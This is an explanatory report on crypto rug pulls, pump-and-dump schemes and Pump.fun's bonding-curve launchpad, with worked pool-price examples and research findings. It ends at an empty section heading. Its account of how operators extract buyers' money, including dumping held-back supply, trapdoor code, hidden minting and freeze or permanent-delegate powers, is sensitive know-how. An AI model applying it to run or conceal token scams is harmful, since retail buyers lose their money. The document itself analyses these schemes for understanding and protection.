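# Crypto rug pulls, pump-and-dump schemes and memecoin fraud as fast illicit income

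## Tokens, trading pools and the schemes built on them

Rug pulls, pump-and-dump schemes and memecoin frauds make quick money from a crypto token at the expense of its buyers. Someone creates a token, or quietly collects much of the supply of an existing one, then persuades other people to buy and leaves with their money. This often takes less than an hour. The names of the schemes overlap, but most of them now rely on a token that costs almost nothing to make and an exchange where it can be traded without anyone's permission.

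### Tokens, wallets and memecoins

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. A token is a unit of account created on an existing blockchain, and anyone can create one in minutes. According to the developer documentation of Solana, the blockchain where most memecoins now trade, each token has a ledger entry that lists its total supply and up to two addresses with special powers. The mint authority can create more units, and the freeze authority can stop a holder from transferring theirs. The token's creator can give up both powers. Nothing in the entry ties the token to a company, a product or a named person.

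A wallet is a blockchain address with its own secret key. *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a bulletin from the SEC, the US securities regulator, explains that a wallet stores only the keys. The tokens stay on the ledger, and whoever has the key can move them. Anyone can see on-chain, meaning in the public ledger, that wallet A sent tokens to wallet B. But one person can control thousands of wallets, and a good deal of the fraud depends on outsiders not knowing whether the same person controls both A and B.

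A memecoin is a token with no product or cash flow behind it that people buy because of a joke, a person or a trend. In an interpretation issued with the US commodities regulator, the SEC (2026) adds that the creator gathers an enthusiastic online crowd to buy the coin and keep trading it. Dogecoin, created as a joke in 2013, was the first memecoin. Mongardini and Mei (2025) report in *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* that the market was worth over $117 billion by 2024. Among the roughly 20,700 memecoins they could price, however, the median market value was only $4,100 and the median price was four millionths of a dollar. At that price, ten dollars buys 2.5 million tokens, and Mongardini and Mei think the appeal of owning so many is part of the sales pitch.

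### Exchanges and pools

A centralised exchange is a company that matches buyers' orders with sellers' orders and, according to Lee's *Decrypting Crypto*, also handles users' funds. The company chooses which tokens to list, so someone with a new token needs the company's approval to sell it there.

A decentralised exchange is a program on a blockchain. Harvey, Hasbrouck and Saleh (2024) define it as an exchange that all investors can use and that sets the terms of every trade by a formula fixed in advance. Anyone can open a market on Uniswap, the best-known example, so fraudsters can list tokens that no one has vetted. Nobody can pause Uniswap's core programs or reverse a trade, so the exchange cannot return buyers' money.

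Instead of orders there is a liquidity pool, a shared reserve of two assets, and people trade against the pool itself. Take a pool that holds a token and SOL, which is Solana's own currency. Call the amount of SOL x and the number of tokens y. The usual rule is

x × y = k

where k is a constant. Someone who puts SOL in may take out just enough tokens to keep the product at k. A very small purchase swaps SOL for tokens in the ratio of x to y, so the price of one token, in SOL, is x/y. *High-Frequency Trading on Decentralized On-Chain Exchanges* (2020) puts pools of this type at over 75% of the liquidity in formula-priced markets at the time. Trades leave k alone. It changes only when someone deposits assets in the pool or withdraws them.

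Suppose, ignoring fees, that a founder makes a token and deposits 100 SOL and 1,000,000 tokens. Buyers then spend a total of 100 SOL.

| | SOL in the pool (x) | Tokens in the pool (y) | k | Price (x/y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the founder's deposit | 100 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 0.0001 SOL |
| After the buyers spend 100 SOL | 200 | 500,000 | 100,000,000 | 0.0004 SOL |

The price has risen fourfold because the pool now holds twice the SOL and half the tokens. The formula produces this rise without anyone judging the token to be worth four times as much. The buyers paid 0.0002 SOL per token on average, but earlier buyers paid less than later ones. The first 10 SOL bought about 90,900 tokens, and the last 10 SOL bought about 26,300.

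At the new price, the buyers' 500,000 tokens are worth 200 SOL on paper, double what they spent. If they all sold, though, they would push the price back down the same curve and get 100 SOL between them. *Serial Rug-Pull-Like Exits on Pump.fun* (Gafarov, 2026) shows that the paper value of q tokens is 1 + q/y times what selling them would bring, which here is a factor of 2. Those who sold first would also get much more, since the first half of the tokens would bring in about 67 SOL and the second half about 33.

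Real memecoins can have quoted market values far greater than the money in their trading pools. Mongardini and Mei looked at 47 with a quoted market value above $1 billion and found that more than half had under $1,000 of liquidity.

A depositor receives pool tokens, which are a receipt for a share of whatever the pool holds. Under the second version of Uniswap, the holder can redeem them at any time. The founder in the example made the only deposit, so the founder's pool tokens are a claim on everything in the pool. At this point the pool holds 200 SOL and 500,000 tokens, the buyers hold another 500,000 tokens, and nobody has sold yet.

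### Where a gain has to come from

Now count only the cash, and treat unsold tokens as worth nothing. Write G for the operators' gain, adding together all the wallets they control, O for the gain of all other traders, F for fees that leave the system and R for the money still in the pool. Gafarov shows that in a closed market

G + O + F + R = 0

In the example, the founder has put 100 SOL into the pool and the buyers together have put in another 100, so with no fees the pool holds 200. The founder profits only by taking out more than 100 SOL, and everything above 100 is money the buyers put in. Shares can make all their holders richer because the company sells things to people who aren't shareholders, but a memecoin has no such customers. Its only new money comes from later buyers, who are already counted among the buyers here.

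Operators therefore can't create wealth by trading among their own wallets. One wallet's purchase and another's matching sale cancel out inside G, leaving only the fee. If an exchange takes 1% each way, sending 100 SOL through the pool and straight back costs about 2 SOL. Faked trading can profit operators only if it brings in other people's money.

Gafarov also simulated the whole process, with a team that launches a token, buys early and sells out before everyone else. Across 10,000 runs, the team gained 29.6 SOL on average and other traders lost 39.8. Of that loss, 5.1 SOL went to fees and about the same amount stayed in the pool. These figures show how the traders' losses are divided in the simulation, but they are a poor guide to real profits because Gafarov did not estimate the settings from actual trades.

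The identity is hard to apply to real data because it is exact only for someone who can see every wallet, transfer and trading venue. A researcher can't treat a suspected team's total recorded sales as the victims' loss, because the team may have received tokens or paid costs that those records don't show.

### What the names mean

In a rug pull, a token's makers draw in buyers, remove the value behind the token and abandon it. *From Hype to Collapse* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides rug pulls by method. In a hard rug pull, the makers write a harmful function into the token's code, such as one that blocks sales, and use it against holders. In a soft rug pull, they withdraw the assets from the token's trading pool, or sell a large holding of their own into it, using functions that work as designed.

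Other researchers use "hard" and "soft" to describe speed. *CRPWarner* (2024) defines a hard rug pull as abrupt and a soft one as drawn out, but notes that there is no agreed standard for separating the two. *From Viral to Void* (2026) similarly distinguishes between taking all the funds at once and moving them out gradually. A founder who empties an ordinary pool in a single transaction has therefore committed a soft rug pull if the terms refer to method, and a hard one if they refer to speed. Method is the better test, if only because anyone who can read the code can apply it.

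In a pump-and-dump, operators raise a token's price through coordinated buying or false promotion, then sell to the people who bought in after them. They need not have created the token. A honeypot is a token that victims can buy but cannot sell. Its price chart can look very good because hardly anyone is able to sell. Mongardini and Mei found that a security scanner had flagged 28 honeypots among 707 memecoins whose price had more than doubled in three months.

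Researchers don't separate these categories. *Comprehensive Analysis of Rug Pull Causes, Datasets, and Detection Tools in DeFi* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) lists 34 root causes of rug pulls, including pump-and-dumps, honeypot-style sale bans and counterfeits of better-known tokens. Chen and colleagues started from 117 tokens they had traced through published fraud reports and confirmed as rug pulls. The operators had pumped and dumped in 89 of them, so headlines about rug pulls on Solana are mostly about pump-and-dumps. They had withdrawn the pool in 26 and frozen the victims' tokens in only 2.

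### A scam or a flop

A memecoin can also fail without anyone stealing anything. Mongardini and Mei followed 20,327 memecoins for three months, and 6,462 had no trading at all. This could be the aftermath of a scam, or people could have lost interest in a joke. Buyers can lose as much on a token that fails as on a fraudulent one. The difference is deception, which depends on what the makers planned, what they told buyers, and what they hid.

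According to *RPHunter* (2025), a rug pull mimics the first steps of an ordinary launch, in which a developer creates a token and funds a pool. Responsible developers often then lock their pool tokens in a program that prevents sudden withdrawal. The lock is decent evidence that the developer won't suddenly empty the pool, but it doesn't rule out other schemes. Chen and colleagues describe operators who give up their pool tokens to win trust and then dump a stock of tokens they had set aside.

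This makes scams hard to count. Chen and colleagues applied automatic rules to 100,063 tokens that appeared on three Solana exchanges in the first half of 2025, and labelled 76,469 of them (about 76%) as rug pulls. Their rule for a pump-and-dump requires a sustained fall in the pool's token balance and in the number of holders, with at least about 73% of holders gone. The rule doesn't take into account who sold or what anyone had promised, so a token that simply flopped and lost its buyers over an afternoon might well meet it.

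Three researchers then checked 382 of the labelled tokens by hand and overturned just one label, for The First Revenue Backed Community Coin, which had looked like a rug pull until its community took it over and revived it. That is an impressive rate, but they were largely checking whether each token's history matched the definition. The comparison group doesn't help much either, because it contains successful tokens and not the honest failures that would make a more useful comparison. Chen and colleagues compared 117 confirmed scams, which had a median life of about 17 minutes, with 65 legitimate tokens, which had a median life of more than a year. They had chosen those 65 for their verified status and high score for organic trading.

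So the 76% is best read as the share of tokens that behaved like rug pulls. Gafarov is stricter and writes only of "rug-pull-like" exits, arguing that insiders selling during a collapse does not establish deception, or even that one person owned the wallets. That caution seems right for any finding based on trading records alone.

### From listed coins to mass launches

Early crypto pump-and-dump schemes relied on coins that centralised exchanges already listed, so organisers did not need to create their own. They chose a coin, announced it to a crowd on Telegram or Discord, and sold while others rushed to buy. Xu and Livshits identified over 300 of these pumps, according to Mongardini and Mei.

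Uniswap removed that requirement. *From x\*y=k to Uniswap Hooks* (2024) recounts that the first version, in 2018, traded tokens only against ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and that the second, in May 2020, let tokens trade directly against each other. Makers of Ethereum tokens can write their own program for each one, so the fraud could now be written into the token itself. Sun and colleagues describe Dogecoin 3.0, a case in which a function meant to destroy tokens secretly let the owner create them. More than 300 investors lost close to $70,000 in total.

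Mongardini and Mei count fewer than ten new memecoins a month in their data up to 2020. The bull market of late 2020 coincided with the arrival of BNB Smart Chain, a blockchain that runs Ethereum-style programs for much lower fees, and memecoin makers moved there in large numbers. BNB Smart Chain still had the largest share of the sample Mongardini and Mei collected in October 2024, with 47% against 34% for Solana and 11% for Ethereum, but the new launches were going to Solana. Creation peaked in June and July 2024 with the rise of Pump.fun, a launchpad (a website that creates a token and opens trading in it within seconds).

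Chen and colleagues note that a Pump.fun user can launch a token by supplying a name and an image and paying less than $20, whereas an Ethereum launch typically requires someone who can program. But Solana tokens run on shared standard code, so a maker can't write a hidden backdoor into one. (Chen and colleagues slightly overstate this limit, as Solana's newer token program has optional extensions.) Makers can still abuse the built-in freeze authority, but that accounts for only 461 of the paper's 76,469 labelled tokens. In nearly all the rest, the operators took the money through ordinary transactions, by selling tokens or withdrawing the pool.

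## How a rug pull takes the money

In the example, the pool now holds 200 SOL and 500,000 tokens, and the founder owns all the pool tokens. The founder can redeem them in a single transaction, which empties the pool. Having deposited 100 SOL, the founder leaves with 200 and gains the 100 SOL that the buyers spent. The buyers keep their 500,000 tokens but have nothing to trade them against.

According to *From Viral to Void*, operators tend to withdraw nearly everything at once to get the cash before the price collapses. Any holder who sells before the operator withdraws takes out SOL that the operator would otherwise have collected.

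### Selling a held-back supply

A founder who has locked the pool tokens can't withdraw the pool, but can still take most of the money by selling the tokens they kept. Suppose the founder created 5,500,000 tokens, put 1,000,000 of them in the pool with 100 SOL, and kept 4,500,000. Buyers then spent 100 SOL on 500,000 tokens, which brought the pool to 200 SOL and the quoted price to 0.0004 SOL. At that price, the founder's tokens are worth 1,800 SOL. Selling them all raises the number of tokens in the pool to 5,000,000, so the SOL has to fall to 20 to keep the product of the two amounts at 100,000,000. The founder receives 180 SOL, a tenth of the quoted value, and gains 80 after subtracting the deposit. If the buyers then sold all their tokens, they would get back less than 2 of the 100 SOL they had spent.

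A token's headline market value is usually its latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence, which here comes to 2,200 SOL. The founder could have raised the market value for free by making more tokens. Holding back 9,500,000 tokens instead of 4,500,000 would raise it to 4,200 SOL. But the pool holds only 200 SOL, which is the most anyone could take out, so selling the whole stock would bring in 190 SOL instead of 180.

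Real launches show the same gap on a larger scale. Fortune (2026) reports that NYC Token, a memecoin promoted by former New York mayor Eric Adams, briefly reached a market value of $600 million, while its developer probably netted about $1 million. It is unclear whether Adams received any of that. HAWK, internet celebrity Haliey Welch's token, reached nearly $500 million in December 2024. Insiders made $3 million from it, according to figures from the analytics firm Bubblemaps in Fortune (2024). Such estimates can miss wallets that nobody has linked to insiders, but the actual takings would have to be more than a hundred times higher to approach the tokens' peak market values. Most of the market value lost when such a token crashes was never money that anyone could take.

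The pool formula can also show that a report is doubtful. *From Viral to Void* describes Second Uncle Coin, a 2022 token on BNB Smart Chain. Its makers put in 500 BNB (the chain's own currency), then worth about $120,000, pushed the price up thirtyfold and reportedly took about $1.3 million. But a thirtyfold price rise multiplies the BNB in such a pool only by the square root of 30, or about 5.5. The pool would then hold about 2,740 BNB, worth around $660,000, including the makers' own deposit. Unless there was money in other pools, either the reported price rise or the reported takings must be wrong.

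### Traps in the token's code

On Ethereum and similar chains, a token's makers write the program that controls every transfer of it. To sell on Uniswap, a holder transfers tokens to the pool. If the token's program rejects that transfer, the sale fails even when Uniswap's code is sound.

Huynh, Dau and colleagues (2023), in *From Programming Bugs to Multimillion-Dollar Scams*, examined 1,859 tokens that used such tricks to stop buyers from selling at a profit. They call them trapdoor tokens, though several detection tools call them honeypots. They found five kinds of trap, which look like this to a buyer:

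| Trap | What the buyer runs into | Example |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted sellers | Buying works, but every attempt to sell fails | AquaDrops, where only the creator could sell |
| Trading switch | Sales work at first, then stop for everyone but the creator | Connective |
| Limit on transfer size | Sales work until the creator cuts the limit to almost nothing | EVGR, whose creator cut it to 1 |
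| Changeable tax | The sale goes through but pays out little or nothing | 88 Dollar Millionaire, where selling fees rose from 7% to over 100% |
| Deliberate error | Every sale fails, even though the seller is on no blacklist | ELONAJA |

Someone who tried to sell AquaDrops would have seen only the message "something went wrong". Other tokens return a blank error. Either could pass for a technical fault for a while, and a buyer who assumes the network is busy may wait or even buy more.

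A sales ban keeps the buyers' money in the pool until the operators take it by withdrawing the pool or selling their own tokens. In the pool example, buyers with half of the tokens could have sold before the founder acted and taken out about 67 SOL. The founder would then have gained 33 SOL from withdrawing the pool instead of 100.

The best-known case borrowed its name from the Netflix series *Squid Game*. The token went on sale on BNB Smart Chain on October 20, 2021, and its operators promised an online game in which players could earn more tokens. The price rose by thousands of percent, but buyers discovered they couldn't sell. On November 1 the operators drained the pool, and the price fell from $2,861 to a third of a cent. They took an estimated $3.38 million, and the project's website and social media accounts disappeared. The $2,861 was only what the latest buyers were paying, and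 ordinary holders could not have sold at that price.

Some restrictions look more innocent but exempt chosen wallets. Li, Nott-Whaley and colleagues (2026), in *Catching the Rug*, analysed the code of the memecoin Ichimoku Inu. It had a whitelist, a list of wallets with special privileges, that its makers could change after launch. Wallets on the list could trade while trading was closed to everyone else and were exempt from the limits on how much a person could trade or hold. Li and colleagues contrast the coin with Pepe, a legitimate memecoin without such a whitelist.

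Whitelists also have honest uses, such as restricting a token sale to people who have passed an identity check. The code therefore shows what Ichimoku Inu's makers could do to their buyers, but not that they did it. Huynh and colleagues have stronger evidence on this point because they also checked the creators' transaction histories to confirm that the scams had gone ahead.

Hidden minting has the same effect as a held-back supply. If the founder in the example created 4,500,000 new tokens at the last moment and sold them, the sale would bring in the same 180 SOL. But a buyer who had checked the list of large holders beforehand would have found nothing wrong, because the tokens didn't exist yet. Makers can hide the power to mint in a function that appears to do something else, as in the Dogecoin 3.0 case.

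The owner of an upgradeable token can change its rules after buyers have read the code. Nobody can alter a program once it is on Ethereum, so these tokens use a proxy, a permanent program that passes its instructions on to a second program. The owner can later point the proxy to a different second program with different rules. Honest developers use upgrades to fix bugs, but a buyer's inspection is valid only until the next upgrade. The makers of Elongate Deluxe used a simpler method to hide harmful code. They kept the token's own code clean-looking by putting the harmful part in a separate contract, which they named as if it were protection against bots, and they never published that contract's source code.

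Huynh and colleagues ran their detection tool on Uniswap tokens launched between May 2020 and January 2023 and identified 11,943 trapdoor tokens, bought by about 267,000 addresses. They can't say what share of all tokens were trapdoors because they classified only about 30,000 of the 131,172 tokens listed.

### Why most of these traps fail on Solana

Ackee's *Token Program* explains that the creator of an ordinary Solana token only sends instructions to the shared program. The creator can choose settings such as the supply, but cannot add a secret whitelist, an adjustable tax or a hidden minting function. The two powers a buyer has to check, the mint authority and the freeze authority, are both publicly visible.

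A creator who keeps the mint authority can create new tokens and sell them into the pool. With the freeze authority, the creator can freeze buyers' accounts after they buy, which turns the token into a honeypot. But having a freeze authority doesn't prove bad intent. Helius, a Solana software company, gives the example of USDC, a token pegged to the dollar, where freezing can stop thieves from moving stolen funds.

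Solana has since added features that make some of the old traps possible. In January 2024, it introduced optional features for businesses that need more control over their tokens, according to CoinDesk's *Solana Delivers 'Token Extensions' to Attract Compliance-Minded Token Developers* (2024). One of these, the transfer hook, runs another program on every transfer. That program can reject the transfer, so a creator can once again write rules about who may sell. Another feature charges a fee on each transfer, and Solana's *Extensions* also lists one that lets the creator pause all transfers.

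The permanent delegate is harsher than any of the traps in the table. Whoever holds this power can move or destroy the tokens in every holder's account, according to Solana's *What Is a Permanent Delegate?* Coinspeaker's *Solana Scammers Are Burning Tokens from Inside User Wallets* describes a buyer whose tokens disappeared seven seconds after the purchase. PayPal uses a permanent delegate in its dollar token, but it's hard to think of a good reason for one in a memecoin. Creators have to choose most of these features when they make the token, so buyers can see from the start which ones are present, unlike many Ethereum buyers.

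### Three patterns on Solana

Chen and colleagues labelled 76,469 Solana tokens as rug pulls and sorted them by how the operators took the money. They measured each token's life from its creation until the operators first took a profit.

| Pattern | Tokens | Share | Median life | A quarter lasted longer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling off held-back supply | 60,402 | 79% | 32 minutes | 70 minutes |
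| Withdrawing the pool | 15,606 | 20% | 55 minutes | 23 hours |
| Freezing buyers' accounts | 461 | 0.6% | 11.6 hours | 4.7 days |

Chen and colleagues write that the median life is under an hour for all three patterns, but their own figures for frozen accounts contradict this. Schemes that freeze accounts may last longer because other holders can't sell, so the operators can wait for more buyers. Operators who plan to sell or withdraw have to act quickly, since any other holder can sell first and leave less for them.

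The lifespans are probably too short, because Chen and colleagues designed their detector around the first 24 hours after a token's creation. When they checked 100 tokens it had cleared, they found nine rug pulls it had missed, mostly slow ones that played out over three to seven days. Other tokens in that sample became rug pulls only after the detection window closed. The count of sell-offs is the least certain of the three, because its rule can include tokens that simply failed.

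According to Huynh and colleagues, a team led by Mazorra had already divided Ethereum rug pulls in much the same way. The categories were "simple" rug pulls, in which the makers withdraw the pool, "sell" rug pulls, in which they dump their own tokens, and "trapdoor" rug pulls, in which buyers can't sell. The match between the two blockchains is reassuring, but both classifications mix ways to get money out (withdrawing and dumping) with ways to keep buyers in (freezes and trapdoors). An operator who blocks sales must still withdraw or dump to get paid, so many cases could fit two categories. Chen and colleagues dealt with this in their confirmed cases by assigning each token to its main method.

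### What locks and renounced powers protect

A lock stops the founder from withdrawing the pool until the lock expires. In the example, this left 20 SOL in the pool after the founder had dumped the held-back tokens. But the founder still owns the pool tokens and, if nobody trades in the meantime, can collect those 20 SOL when the lock ends. The total gain is then 100 SOL, the same as from withdrawing the pool on the first day. Destroying the pool tokens permanently prevents a withdrawal, but the founder can still sell the held-back tokens.

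Locks also vary in quality. *From Viral to Void* mentions some that last three days or a week, and some that cover only the project's own tokens and not the valuable currency paired with them in the pool. It considers a lock reliable if a third party runs it and it lasts at least six months. Some announced locks don't exist. The paper reports that Second Uncle Coin's makers advertised "$1 million locked" when they had put in about $120,000 and locked none of it.

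Many fraudsters were willing to use lock contracts. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Mazorra's team that 90% of the tokens using them eventually turned malicious. That rate is not evidence that locks make fraud more likely, because about 98% of all the tokens in that team's dataset were scams (26,957 out of 27,588).

Giving up powers over the token protects buyers against different methods. A Solana creator who removes the mint and freeze authorities fixes the supply and can no longer freeze holders' accounts. Solana's documentation describes both removals as permanent. Neither affects the pool or the tokens the creator already holds. A buyer who checked only the freeze authority would have had no protection against more than 99% of the rug pulls that Chen and colleagues labelled.

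The usual way to reassure buyers on Ethereum is to renounce ownership of the token's contract, which should disable the functions reserved for the owner. But a creator can secretly give another wallet the same control beforehand, as Huynh and colleagues found in a token called DYDZ. Its buyers could see that the creator had given up ownership but not that the creator was still in control. Sun and colleagues include hidden owners among the causes of rug pulls that they added from industry reports.

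## Launchpads and the pricing of new tokens

Launchpads spare buyers some of these checks. Every token on a launchpad follows the same program, and its creator never owns a trading pool they could empty. Pump.fun, the largest launchpad on Solana, opened in January 2024. Its three English founders say they built it because they were frustrated with memecoin trading and the risk of rug pulls.

### From the form to the first trade

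After a creator connects a wallet and enters a name, ticker symbol and image for the token, Pump.fun's program creates one billion tokens. It offers 793.1 million of them for sale and sets aside the other 206.9 million for a trading pool that it may open later (Marino, Naviglio and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens*). The creator gets no free tokens but can make the first purchase as part of the launch.

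According to Pump.fun's fee page, last edited around October 2025, launching a token is free, or costs 0.025 SOL (about $2.50 at late October 2026 prices) if the creator also buys some of it. Traders pay a 1.25% fee on every purchase and sale, with 0.95% going to Pump.fun and 0.30% to the creator. A creator whose token has 1,000 SOL of trading earns 3 SOL without selling any tokens.

### The bonding curve

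In the earlier pool example, the founder had to deposit 100 SOL before anyone could trade. A Pump.fun creator deposits nothing. Instead, the program prices tokens as if the pool already held 30 SOL. These 30 SOL are virtual, meaning that they exist only in the formula and nobody can withdraw them. If s is the real SOL that traders have paid in, minus what they have taken out, and y is the number of tokens in the formula, the rule is

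(30 + s) × y = k

In a simplified example, a curve has no fees and starts with one billion tokens, so k is 30 billion. Two people buy, then both sell.

| | Virtual plus real SOL | Real SOL | Tokens | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 0 | 1,000 million | 0.030 SOL |
| First buyer pays 10 SOL for 250 million tokens | 40 | 10 | 750 million | 0.053 SOL |
| Second buyer pays 20 SOL for 250 million tokens | 60 | 30 | 500 million | 0.120 SOL |
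| First buyer sells for 20 SOL | 40 | 10 | 750 million | 0.053 SOL |
| Second buyer sells for 10 SOL | 30 | 0 | 1,000 million | 0.030 SOL |

The first buyer doubles their money and the second loses half, although nobody lied or tampered with any code. If the second buyer had sold first, both would have broken even. The first buyer can't lose on a fee-free curve, but the second can profit only if someone buys after them.

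The price of a token is (30 + s)²/k, so each extra SOL raises it by more than the one before. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates what this costs someone who copies another trader. If the formula's token balance is Y and one person buys d tokens, the next person to buy d tokens pays Y/(Y − 2d) times as much. In the example, Y is 1,000 and d is 250, so the second buyer pays twice as much.

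The formula for Pump.fun's curve starts with 1,073 million tokens, of which 279.9 million are virtual. Ignoring fees, the first 10 SOL buys about 268 million tokens, more than a quarter of the total supply. Once traders have paid in 75 SOL, another 10 SOL buys only about 27 million. If the first buyer sold everything at that point, they would take about 56 of the 85 SOL on the curve, leaving 29 for people who had paid 75. The last buyer is in the worst position, because they would get back less than 1 of their 10 SOL if everyone else sold first.

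### Graduation

A token graduates once traders have paid in about 85 SOL, or roughly $8,700 at late October 2026 prices. By then the curve has sold all 793.1 million tokens on offer, and the price has risen almost fifteenfold. The program closes the curve and moves the 85 SOL, less a small transaction cost, into an ordinary pool on PumpSwap, Pump.fun's own decentralised exchange. It adds the 206.9 million tokens it had set aside, which is just enough to keep the price from jumping:

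115/279.9 ≈ 85/206.9 ≈ 0.41 SOL per million tokens

At that price, the billion tokens have a quoted market value of about 411 SOL, nearly five times the money in the pool.

Graduation leaves the price unchanged but makes it easier to push down. Ignoring fees, all the buyers would get back the full 85 SOL if they sold just before graduation, but about 67 SOL if they sold just after it. This is because a pool priced by this formula can never pay out all its SOL, and after graduation the remainder is real money instead of virtual. Marino and colleagues document creators systematically pumping and dumping their tokens, and argue that this change gives creators a reason to sell before graduation.

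Graduating tokens used to move to Raydium, an independent exchange, and Pump.fun charged 6 SOL for each one. It dropped that charge in 2025, according to Blockworks' *Pump.fun (Bonding Curve)*.

### What the design removed and what it left

The standard program prevents creators from secretly blocking sales of their tokens, which is one reason Marino and colleagues chose to study Pump.fun. A Pump.fun creator also has no pool tokens to redeem, because the money in a graduated token's pool comes from traders.

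This protection covers only the pools that the program opens at graduation. Pump.fun's developer notes distinguish these from normal PumpSwap pools, which users open themselves. Depositors can still withdraw from user-opened pools, so a token's presence on PumpSwap doesn't rule out a pool withdrawal.

Pump.fun has removed the easiest way to steal from a pool, but early buyers' profit still comes from later buyers, as Gafarov (2026) notes in *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad*. A pump-and-dump works the same way, and Pump.fun lets anyone start one without putting up capital.

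### Who earns the fees

After graduation, the fee depends on the token's market value, measured in SOL. These are some of the levels on Pump.fun's fee page:

| Stage | Total fee | To Pump.fun | To the creator | To those who fund the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the curve | 1.25% | 0.95% | 0.30% | – |
| Graduated, worth up to 420 SOL | 1.25% | 0.93% | 0.30% | 0.02% |
| Graduated, worth 420 to 1,470 SOL | 1.20% | 0.05% | 0.95% | 0.20% |
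| Graduated, worth over 98,000 SOL | 0.30% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.20% |

A newly graduated token is worth about 411 SOL. If its price rises by little more than 2%, its value passes 420 SOL and Pump.fun's share of each trade drops from 0.93% to 0.05%. The company earns 19 times as much from 1 SOL of trading on the curve as from 1 SOL of trading in a token worth more than 420 SOL, so it has a strong interest in a steady supply of new tokens, whether or not they last.

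Until August 2024, creators paid a fee to launch a token. Pump.fun then moved that fee to the first buyer and promised creators 0.5 SOL, then worth $80, if their token completed the curve, as The Block's *Pump.fun shifts token deployment fees to first buyers* (2024) reports. In 2025 it began paying creators 0.05% of trading volume on PumpSwap. The Block's *Pump.Fun's DEX PumpSwap introduces revenue-sharing for token creators* estimates that creators would have earned about $5.6 million at that rate on April's volume of $11.2 billion. A sliding scale replaced the flat rate that September, after critics complained that small creators were getting very little.

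Pump.fun changed its rules again in 2026. Pump.fun's *Creator Rewards Sharing* lets creators split their fees among several people, and a later update locks the split after they first set it. A creator can no longer promise the fees to someone, attract buyers and then quietly redirect the money. Creators can also launch a "cashback" coin, which returns their 0.30% fee to its traders. They have to choose between cashback and fees at launch, and DEXTools' *Pump.fun Cashback Coins* presents the choice as a sign of a creator's commitment. It seems a weak sign, because a creator who plans to dump tokens loses very little by giving up the fee. The four trades in the example total 60 SOL, so the creator's fee on them would have been 0.18 SOL, compared with the first buyer's gain of 10 SOL.

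### How many tokens, and how many graduate

By January 2025, a year after the site opened, its users had launched more than 6 million tokens. Marino and colleagues counted 655,770 new tokens in September 2025, or about 21,900 a day, from 243,123 creator addresses. Only 4,338 of them (0.66%) graduated, though the paper gives the share as about 0.63%.

Gafarov's more recent and unusually thorough record covers 88.3 hours in late September 2026. Gafarov collected it block by block to study groups of wallets that trade together. Users launched 200,443 tokens in that time, or about 54,500 a day. Of the 154,045 launches with complete records, 53% never held more than 1 SOL on their curve, about a quarter reached 5 SOL, and 2.8% graduated.

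The incomplete records are mostly launches in which nobody bought anything, so the graduation rate for all launches is probably closer to 2%, still about three times the rate a year earlier. A lower SOL price may partly explain the increase. A token graduates at a market value of 411 SOL, which Marino and colleagues put at about $69,000 but which was worth only about $42,000 at late October 2026 prices. Gafarov's sample also covers only four days. The analytics firm Bitquery examined 8.2 million launches from October 2025 to October 2026, an average of about 22,500 a day, so Gafarov may have sampled an unusually busy week.

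A much lower graduation rate of 0.198% still circulates, but its author withdrew it in September 2026. Kamat (2026) explains the mistake in *What Auditing 832,941 Pump.fun Launches Taught Me About Memecoin "Success"*. Her software followed the stream of new launches, so it monitored most tokens closely for only their first few minutes. If it stopped monitoring a token before detecting a graduation, it recorded the token as having failed to graduate within 24 hours.

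Graduation means only that buyers, possibly including the creator, paid in 85 SOL. A low graduation rate doesn't measure fraud, because a token that never attracts even $100 has hardly any victims.

### Revenue and rivals

Pump.fun had earned nearly $800 million by mid-2025. That July it raised about $1.3 billion by selling its own token, PUMP, including $600 million from the public in 12 minutes. Its fee income was already falling. DEXTools, a crypto charting site, puts it at $148.1 million in January 2025 and $31.8 million in January 2026.

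Competition may account for some of the fall. Blockworks' *Pump.fun adopts dynamic fee model as market share surges past Bonk* reports that Pump.fun lost ground in 2025 to Bonk, a rival Solana launchpad, but had overtaken it again by September. Raydium runs another rival, LaunchLab, which also starts tokens on a curve and then moves them to a pool. Raydium's *How creator fees work* explains that the website hosting a launch sets the creator's fee on the curve. Creators could also receive a continuing share of the pool's fees for tokens that graduated before August 17, 2026, but for later graduates that share goes to the hosting website.

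### Are the launches fair?

Pump.fun calls itself "the fairest way to launch and trade memecoins on Solana". It says it has no presales or team allocations, promises everyone equal access from the start, and warns that prices can move quickly. The founders have argued that technical measures cannot easily stop creators from dumping their tokens, so the site instead shows buyers how much the largest holders own.

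Everyone trades on the same pricing formula, and the ledger records every trade. But buyers don't all pay the same price, and a creator who buys during the launch gets the lowest one. Gafarov's figures imply that creators bought during the launch for roughly 60% of tokens. A list of large holders is also of limited use, because one person can spread tokens over many wallets.

Critics object that Pump.fun gets paid whatever happens to the buyers. At a 0.95% fee, the four trades in the example would earn it 0.57 SOL. It would earn the same if the two buyers sold in the opposite order and neither lost anything. Some buyers have sued the company, and in October 2026 traders organised a boycott. *Pump Fun offers $2.5M prize as traders boycott its missing airdrop* (Lyon, 2026) lists "numerous rug pulls" among their complaints. The traders were also angry that Pump.fun had not given them free tokens,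 so the boycott was partly a dispute over who should share in the platform's profits.

Pump.fun has since conceded that its launches are less equal than it advertises. In November 2026 it announced a "Block 0" fee, an extra charge on trades in the same block as a token's launch, to start on December 4. *打擊迷因幣搶先交易 Pump.fun祭出創世區塊手續費* (方, 2026) reports the company's explanation that some traders use bundled buys (several purchases submitted to execute together) to get in before anyone else can. Co-founder Alon Cohen admitted that the fee might not end the practice but said it would make bundling more expensive.

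The fee exempts the creator's main wallet, so the person best placed to buy first can still avoid it. None of the money goes directly to the later buyers who lose money. Half is for buying and destroying PUMP tokens, and the rest is for product development and community rewards. Pump.fun had already spent about $463.5 million on buying and destroying PUMP by late September.

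## Insider holdings, sniper bots and faked trading

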